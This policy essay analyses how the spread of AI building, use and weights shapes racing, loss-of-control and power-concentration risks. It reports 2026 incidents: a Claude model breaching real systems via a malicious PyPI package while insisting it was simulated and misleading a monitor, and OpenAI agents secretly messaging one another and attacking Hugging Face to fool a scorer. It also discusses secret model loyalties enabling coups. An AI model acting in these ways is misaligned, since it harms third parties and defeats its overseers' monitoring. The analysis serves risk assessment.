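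The argument is that almost every industry can use general-purpose technologies such as electricity, so a country gains most when many ordinary firms adopt them, wherever they were invented. Widespread adoption requires engineers, training and links between universities and business. Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* supports the argument with cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, as Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) notes. The argument challenges an older theory that countries rise by dominating a few leading industries, according to Wellisz's review, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024).

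Ding's example of a country that observers overrated is the Soviet Union, which invented a good deal but spread its inventions poorly. He saw a similar weakness in China. He split the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups of indicators and averaged each country's world rankings:

| | Average rank for innovation | Average rank for diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

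The United States was far ahead of China in adopting new technology, though the two were almost level in inventing it. In 2018 over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than twice the Chinese share. These figures are old, and AI may spread differently from cloud computing. Ding was also too confident about how far China lagged in building AI. He told the committee that Chinese language models were years behind, but by late 2026 they were months behind. This is a reason to check his ranking of China against newer data, though it doesn't refute his argument about adoption.

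Ding's historical cases concern economic growth over decades. He says his testimony applies less to military power, where prioritizing innovation may be right, but adds that an army can be first with a new system and still be slow to adopt it across its branches. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about a state that uses superhuman AI scientists to develop decisive weapons before anyone can respond. If that is possible, the state could win without waiting for thousands of factories to adopt AI. No past technology did its own research, so historical cases can't settle the question.

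Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with Ding. They warn that a country can pioneer a breakthrough and still fall behind if it fails to integrate the technology. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise describes the competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse. A government that believed this would have less to fear from being second. In Armstrong's terms, *e* would be lower, and the leader could take more safety precautions with the same lead.

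Ding's argument changes what to measure when the contest is over national wealth. A scenario about which country will be richer in 2050 should record adoption across the economy, and the number of frontier builders may be of little use. A scenario about a race to build the first superintelligence should still record the builders and their leads.

### How use feeds the race

Customers help pay for the next model. If one developer has twice its rival's training budget and the price of a given capability falls 16-fold a year, the rival will be three months behind (ln 2 / ln 16 of a year). If revenue from customers raises the budget ratio to four, the rival will be six months behind. In Armstrong's model, that longer lead would let the leader be more careful, and a shorter lead would have the opposite effect. Growth in use can therefore make a race less dangerous or more dangerous, depending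 on whether the revenue goes to the leader or the rival.

Serving customers also takes chips away from research. In Gan's model, customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same compute, and halving the share for capability research delays the finish from 18 months to about 22. But the model leaves out what customers pay. OpenAI's compute has grown quickly even though customers use about half of it, which suggests that the money matters more than the lost chips. Whichever effect is larger, sales figures would help in estimating next year's lead, but anyone who already knows the current lead doesn't need them to judge the current pressure.

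Distillation, which helps followers catch up, also mostly affects the forecast, because the measured lead already includes any help the follower has had. It does require correcting the count of builders, because a builder that depends on the leader's model to keep up should put less pressure on the leader than an independent one with the same test scores. But the leader may not know which kind of rival it has, and may hurry in either case.

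Military adoption does belong in the measure, because it can make a race more dangerous even when nobody gains the ability to build AI. Suppose two states have the same builders and the same lead of 0.3 as before, but their armed forces start to rely on AI for targeting and cyberattacks. Each state then has more to lose if the other gets a better model. If that raises the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

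## Does loss of control depend on who can build or on who can use?

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Unlike misuse, it does not require anyone to intend harm. The definition also excludes most of what goes wrong with AI today. For example, if an agent deletes a company's database, and the staff switch off the agent and restore a backup, people are still in control.

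People could lose control of a system while developing it or after deploying it. During development, a company might train a dangerously misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something its developer didn't intend, and lose control of it before anyone outside the company knows it exists. That risk depends on B, the number of builders, and on how careful each one is. After deployment, a system that seemed safe might go wrong once it is running in many places. That risk depends on how many agents are running, what they have permission to do, and who has the model's weights and can alter them.

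### Adding up the risk across builders

Suppose that each of *n* builders has a probability *p* of losing control of a system in a given year, and that one builder's failure makes another's no more likely. The probability that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the total risk is about 6% a year for three builders, 17% for nine (the number of developers within a year of the frontier in mid-2026), and 33% for 20. While *p* is small, the total is close to *n* × *p*, so halving each builder's risk helps about as much as halving the number of builders.

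The 2% is invented, because nobody can measure *p*. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of this risk "nascent". Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made their models safer or only better at the tests.

The formula also assumes that the risk from each developer is independent, which is doubtful. Developers use similar training methods, hire one another's staff and sometimes train on one another's outputs, so a flaw in a shared method may appear in all their models. Developers also differ in how much risk they add. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, including evading human control. A follower whose model is too weak to evade human control adds little risk, but one that reaches the dangerous level later with a smaller safety team may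 add a lot.

Changing these assumptions changes the totals considerably:

| Yearly risk for each builder | Total, 3 builders | Total, 20 builders |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, all independent | 6% | 33% |
| 1% of its own, plus a 1% chance of a flaw that affects everyone | 4% | 19% |
| 2%, all from a flaw that affects everyone | 2% | 2% |
| 2% for three leaders, 0.2% for each follower | 6% | 9% |
| 2% for three leaders, 4% for each follower | 6% | 53% |

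If a common flaw causes all the risk, reducing the number of builders from 20 to three does not lower it. A common flaw would also be worse than a single failure, because no developer would have a trustworthy model to help contain the others. In the last two rows, 17 extra builders might add three percentage points of risk or 47, depending on how capable and careful they are. A scenario that specifies only the number of builders, *n*, therefore leaves out most of what determines the risk.

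*p* also depends on *n*, since developers with close rivals may cut back on safety. If AI at some level of capability is very hard to control, three careful developers might manage to control it this year, but a few years later, cheaper training might let 20 developers of varying care reach the same level. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch for models that are inherently uncontrollable at a given level of capability and to prepare ways of restricting their spread.

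### The most optimistic builder

Extra builders can add risk even if all of them are careful and mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when several actors could each take some step alone, and each has to judge whether it would do more good than harm. Even if most of them recognize that a step is harmful, one who misjudges it can go ahead. As the number of actors grows, the most optimistic one is likely to overestimate the step's value by more.

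For example, suppose a training run would do one unit of net harm, and each developer's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of one. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the run is worthwhile. The chance that at least one developer does so is 40% with three developers and 79% with nine. If a majority of the nine had to agree before the run could start, the chance of it going ahead would be under 1%.

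Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position give weight to the others' judgement as well as their own. A developer could, for instance, treat its rivals' decision to hold back as evidence that it has missed something. But it would have to know what they had decided against, and companies have commercial reasons to keep that secret. Deference can also lead a group to block a step that would have done good.

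### Models that acted outside their tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic runs these tests before release, without the cyber safeguards it puts on public models. One of the models was for internal research, and another was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

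Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. To complete its exercise, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

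The internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to "recklessness" in pursuing a task despite possible harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents therefore fall well short of loss of control, but they still matter for estimating *p* because Anthropic's pre-release audits had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. One kind of monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

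Mythos 5 behaved similarly in outside testing. The UK's AISI deliberately gave it internet access, and in nine of 43 test runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

OpenAI had a larger incident in July, while testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Looking for a way to cheat, they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a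 company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and people regained control several days after the damage.

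Two developers with separate staff and models thus had similar failures within months of each other. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that the problem isn't specific to one company and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. OpenAI also says its lessons apply to the whole industry. This is evidence for a common cause, so the independent formula probably exaggerates how much the number of builders matters. It also gives reason to doubt that having only two or three builders would make the world safe.

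### Why the risk was low in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that outsiders' use of its models is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than the company's internal use. This ranking makes sense because customers could not use Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Claude was already leading about a quarter of AI research work inside the company. A misaligned model there could affect its own monitoring or the training of its successors.

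Anthropic judged that its models' misalignment posed a low overall risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

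METR had much wider access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that automates research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low as of July. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If *p* is low because models have limited capability, then it will rise as they improve, even if the number of builders stays the same, unless better safeguards offset the increase. The followers' models are safe for the same reason, so they would lose that protection too, some months after the leaders' models did.

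### When many agents are running

Once a system is in operation, the amount of work agents do is a better guide to the risk than the number of people who could use the system, because an unused account does no harm. Suppose one task in ten million ends in a harmful action that nobody catches in time. At a million tasks a day, that happens about once every ten days, and at a billion, about 100 times a day. The resulting harm depends on the agents' permissions, since an agent that can only draft emails can do much less damage than one that can move money or change a power station's settings.

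Agents in groups can also fail in ways that a single agent wouldn't. In OpenAI's incident, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, and together they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time. The incident involved one builder and no customers, but its scale depended on how many agents were running, so it concerns the operation of AI as much as its development.

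Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of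 a team on a different task.

The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Each agent in a team did its own part, and the team was less likely to test the finished program, notice that the program missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Group chats and having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager agent write a safety specification for everyone.

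That remedy is easier when one organisation runs the whole team. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person but shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four environments, the agents got worse results for the group than one agent serving everybody. With the computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents using GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 never did.

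Paliskara and colleagues also found remedies here. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But each environment needed its own remedy, and when the agents belong to different people, no one may be responsible for providing one.

Copies of one model may also make the same choice at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to divide their requests between two services. Groups did much better when each agent received its own random number than when all nine received the same one, even though the agents chose each service about equally often overall. The risk from a million agents running the same model may therefore be closer to a few very large risks than to a million independent ones.

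These experiments measure poor choices and poor coordination, which people could have corrected. They are weak evidence about catastrophe, but good evidence that a group of agents can behave badly even when each agent in it behaves well.

### Who can correct a running model

The number of people who hold a model's weights, R, matters mainly because it affects whether a developer can correct the model after release. Anthropic calculated that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A developer can add protections like these to a closed model for all its customers at once, but not to copies that people have downloaded.

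People who fine-tune a copy may also change its behaviour in ways they didn't intend, and many won't have the means to check. This makes them like small builders, each with their own *p*. For now, the weights they start from are usually months behind the frontier, so the first system that people can't control is more likely to appear inside a leading developer than on a downloader's server. But if a builder published the weights of a model that was already hard to control, correcting it would require everyone with a copy to cooperate.

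### Does wide use expose failures early?

One argument for giving many people access to AI is that they discover its failures while the failures are still small. Testing alone can't reliably reveal rare problems. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, a developer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. After 100 million independent uses without a failure, that limit drops to about three in 100 million. Users also put models in situations that testers never imagined, and people who have the weights can study a model without its developer's permission.

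The aftermath of the 2026 incidents partly supports this argument. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety. Anthropic also added tests for the behaviours it had found. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Discovering failures can therefore lead to improvement, though a 30% rate is still alarming.

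But developers and governments found these failures through their tests and records, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Millions of people asking for recipes and code would probably never have seen it. The statistics apply only to situations like those already observed, and a misaligned model might behave well until it had an unusual opportunity. Finding such failures also requires somebody to look at the records. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for similar incidents because it had kept them, but nobody could do that for copies of an open-weight model on private servers.

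Learning from failures works only while people can correct them. Toner, who prefers adaptation to nonproliferation as a response to misuse, says her argument doesn't cover loss of control. People have long experience with bad actors getting dangerous tools from new technologies, but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is "much less sanguine" that adapting over time would work in that case. She also considers chip controls more realistic for preventing loss of control than for preventing misuse. They can't stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement, but they could limit how many organisations assemble the enormous clusters needed for frontier training.

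### Before release and after it

The measure to use depends on when people would lose control:

| Stage | What to count | Who could correct the system |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Builders at the dangerous level, and each one's precautions | The developer |
| The developer's own use | The same builders, plus the agents they run and what those agents can change | The developer, if its monitoring still works |
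| Customers' use of a closed model | Agents running, and their permissions | The developer for everyone, and each customer for their own agents |
| Use of published or stolen weights | Holders of the weights, and the agents they run | Each holder separately |

In late 2026, the best starting point for assessing the risk of losing control is the number of frontier builders and the care they take, because the most capable models run inside those companies first. A rule that applied only at public release would have come too late for every incident in Anthropic's September assessment. The later stages will matter more if models with already widespread capabilities can do serious damage, or if companies let agents run important systems with little supervision. Adoption figures would then help measure the risk if they counted agents and their permissions as well as people.

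## What risks arise when few can build or use the best models?

Misuse, racing and loss of control can all get worse as AI capability spreads, but the concentration of power gets worse when capability doesn't spread. A small group with an AI model that nobody else can use might gain a decisive advantage over its competitors, its fellow citizens or its own government. This requires that there be few builders (a small B) and that they keep outsiders from using their best models (a small Q).

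### How exclusive access could help a group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. People who try to seize a state normally need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of those soldiers or officials can refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems could do this work instead, a would-be dictator would need far fewer human supporters.

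The report describes three routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would keep serving that person after other institutions had adopted it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that excels at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. For example, the leaders of a company that had automated its own research might control millions of copies of a model far better than anyone else's.

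Exclusive access to the best models depends on both who can build them and who can use them. Suppose only one company can build a model that finds flaws in almost any computer system. If it sells the model to everyone, the army and the election authority can find and repair the flaws in their own systems. If it keeps the model to itself, only its staff know where the flaws are. A second company with such a model would make a plot by staff at the first riskier, even if neither company had any customers. But a government that could decide who uses each company's models would remove that protection, because it would control access to all the best models.

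But wide use doesn't put everyone on an equal footing. Suppose that in the imaginary world of four builders and two million organisations with accounts, each builder has enough chips to run a million agents and uses half of them for customers.

| Situation | Agents the plotters can direct | Agents other people can direct |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use, and the plotters control one builder | Up to 1 million | 3 million |
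| Narrow use, and the plotters control one builder | Up to 1 million | 3 million, all in the hands of three companies and their few approved users |
| Narrow use, and the plotters control access to all four | Up to 4 million | None at that level |

In the first case, ordinary customers have one agent each on average, so none could resist the plotters alone. Customers can still protect their own systems in advance, and many people know what the model can do. In the second case, the public depends on three companies noticing the plot and choosing to act. In the third, there are still four builders, but they provide no check on one another.

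Wide use does not protect against secret loyalties and may make them more dangerous. If three companies supply every ministry and newspaper, a secret loyalty in one company's model reaches all its customers. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend independent audits for secret loyalties, as well as sharing capabilities with several independent institutions.

No one has attempted a coup of this kind, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning rather than experience. Such a coup would require AI that can replace large numbers of skilled people, and a lead over other developers big enough to matter. In late 2026, agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them, and no developer had recently led for much more than three months. The danger looks small at present, but it would grow quickly if automated research turned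 a three-month lead into a much larger gap in capability.

### How access narrowed in 2026

Until 2026, leading developers generally sold their best finished models to anyone who would pay. On 7 April that year, Anthropic instead limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, because it wanted defenders to repair flaws first and needed better safeguards before offering similar models to everyone. By early June it was expanding access to around 200 organisations, with partners in over 15 countries (9to5Mac, 2026).

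OpenAI followed on 7 May with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that the model's abilities were roughly on par with those of Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). But OpenAI was mainly restricting access to a model that refused less. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the new version mainly for this purpose and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. In the paper's example, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an attack for a published flaw, the version for vetted defenders wrote one, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber would try it on a live target.

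A count of who can use a model should therefore specify what the model will do for them. OpenAI's ordinary customers had nearly all the capability of GPT-5.5-Cyber but weren't permitted to use it for attacks, while most of Anthropic's customers had no access to Mythos Preview.

The US government then took a larger part in these decisions. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

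Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both were built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was for selected defenders and had fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

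The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

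On 26 June, at the government's request but without being ordered to, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The company said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch about 12 days later.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The government finished its framework in August but refused to publish it. Officials could therefore secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and offers no evidence that this has happened. But the weakness it describes would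 exist under any president, and it resembles the case in the last row of the table above, where one authority controls access to every builder's best model.

Overall AI use grew rapidly while access to frontier models narrowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year.

### Will access to the frontier stay selective?

In spring 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that Mythos Preview was an early example of a lasting change. He gave three reasons, which reinforce one another.

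Security is the most visible reason for restricting access to the best models. Developers don't want to sell dangerous capabilities to criminals, and they don't want rivals to distil a model before they have recovered its cost. Both concerns lead them to check users' identities and limit what is available by default.

Computing power also limits access. Selling one more software licence costs almost nothing, but each additional AI user takes up chips that could serve someone else. Leicht expects rich American firms to outbid most foreign buyers for scarce capacity, and thinks Washington might even let American firms buy first.

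Once the US government helps decide who gets a model, it could use that access as leverage in negotiations over other issues. Leicht notes that the Trump administration already links unrelated issues in negotiations, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence during a trade dispute.

He expects new models to be released in stages. American security agencies would get them first, then trusted defenders, then firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get a limited product some months later, and unrestricted access only after the next generation had begun the same process.

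Leicht's argument is compatible with falling prices. In his example, Mythos-level ability might be very cheap in a year, but "Mythos 2" would not be cheaper than Mythos. This fits the rising cost of running record-holding models. His argument matters most to people who need the best model available. For example, if a bank's attackers have this year's model, a lower price on last year's may not help the bank much.

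Epoch AI's figures also support his point about computing power. It estimated that the supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.5-fold, demand relative to supply nearly triples in a year and rises about eightfold in two. These trends can't both continue, because customers can't use more tokens than are produced. Developers would have to raise prices, ration access or get more from each chip. Higher prices and rationing would favour customers with money or political influence.

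Later events in 2026 count against the strongest version of Leicht's forecast. Fable 5 reached the public nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the government reversed its restrictions within three weeks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability in tests. By mid-November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was generally available. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models, with fewer blocks, to security professionals who qualify under one of three tiers. Open-weight models also trail by only a few months, even at building exploits.

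These events broadly fit Leicht's queue, which allows for later release, but they suggest that for most work the wait is weeks rather than most of a year. Restrictions on dangerous skills last longer. Fable 5 passes a blocked cyber request to the older Opus 4.8, so an ordinary customer never gets what a Mythos 5 user gets. Access to each new model's general abilities will probably be wide after a short delay, while access to its most dangerous ones stays selective until an open-weight model catches up. The coup argument requires a long exclusive lead in everything, which would be a much bigger change.

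### Countries that use AI without building it

The United Arab Emirates has the world's highest rate of AI use, but it mostly uses foreign products. A country in this position can lose access to the best models it uses through a decision it has no part in. The US government's June order to suspend access to Fable 5 took effect as soon as it arrived, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

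The procedure gave foreign governments little chance to prepare or object. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department doesn't publish them, and that one covering every foreign national was unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

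The immediate damage was probably modest. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's kept working, so most users could switch to a slightly weaker model. A longer order covering all three leading American developers would be far more serious for a country whose hospitals or tax offices relied on their models.

Restrictions can also outlast the emergency. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal site mythos.one, lists the next version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to American organisations in September. Foreign defenders could have an ordinary Claude subscription and still lack the tool their American counterparts used to find flaws.

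The US government has a commercial reason to avoid restricting foreign access to American models. RANE warns that such limits could help Chinese developers sell their own models abroad. This makes frequent cut-offs less likely, but a country in a dispute with the United States could still lose access.

### What such countries could do

Leicht proposes trading data centres for guaranteed access. Countries could also rely on open-weight models or develop some ability to build their own.

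| Remedy | What the country gains | How it could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting data centres in return for access | The newest closed models (Q) | The developer breaks the contract, or its government forbids access |
| Open-weight models | A copy it controls, usually months behind (R) | It keeps the copy, but publishers may release no newer ones |
| Domestic building | Models it can keep improving, probably further behind (B at a lower level) | It can't get enough chips, staff or money |

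In a hosting deal, a country offers American companies cheap energy or a guaranteed power supply for a data centre, and the companies promise access to their best models. If they break the promise, the country can cut the power and leave the data centre idle. This gives the companies a strong reason to lobby against any US government order to cut off the country's access.

This is the only remedy of the three that provides the newest models, but the June suspension showed its limits. Anthropic had to shut off a product to comply with the law, even though it said hundreds of millions of people could use it. A contract with a foreign government would not have changed that, although pressure from investors might have shortened the suspension. A host country that cut power to the data centre would also hurt itself. Developers may refuse to put their weights in a foreign data centre unless it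 is very secure, so Leicht urges countries that want access to improve their security.

Open weights protect better against a sudden cut-off, since no government can switch off a copy on somebody else's server. The American framework doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), though that could change. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so a country that relies on them swaps one foreign supplier for another. The risk is limited because the new supplier can't withdraw models it has already released, though it can withhold future ones. The country still needs chips to run the models, and thousands of them if it wants to serve millions of people.

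Leicht doubts that middle powers could build frontier systems today, but he wants them to keep some ability to build in case everything else fails. Even if training costs fell 16-fold a year, a country with a hundredth of the leader's budget would trail by at least about 20 months, too far behind to match attackers who have the newest models. A smaller programme that adapts published weights would cost much less, and its engineers could keep an abandoned open-weight model useful for longer.

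It makes sense for most of these countries to secure chips and an open-weight fallback before bargaining for frontier access. A hosting deal can serve both purposes if it reserves part of the data centre for the host's own use. If the country suddenly lost access to frontier models, it would still have somewhere to run a model from a few months earlier.
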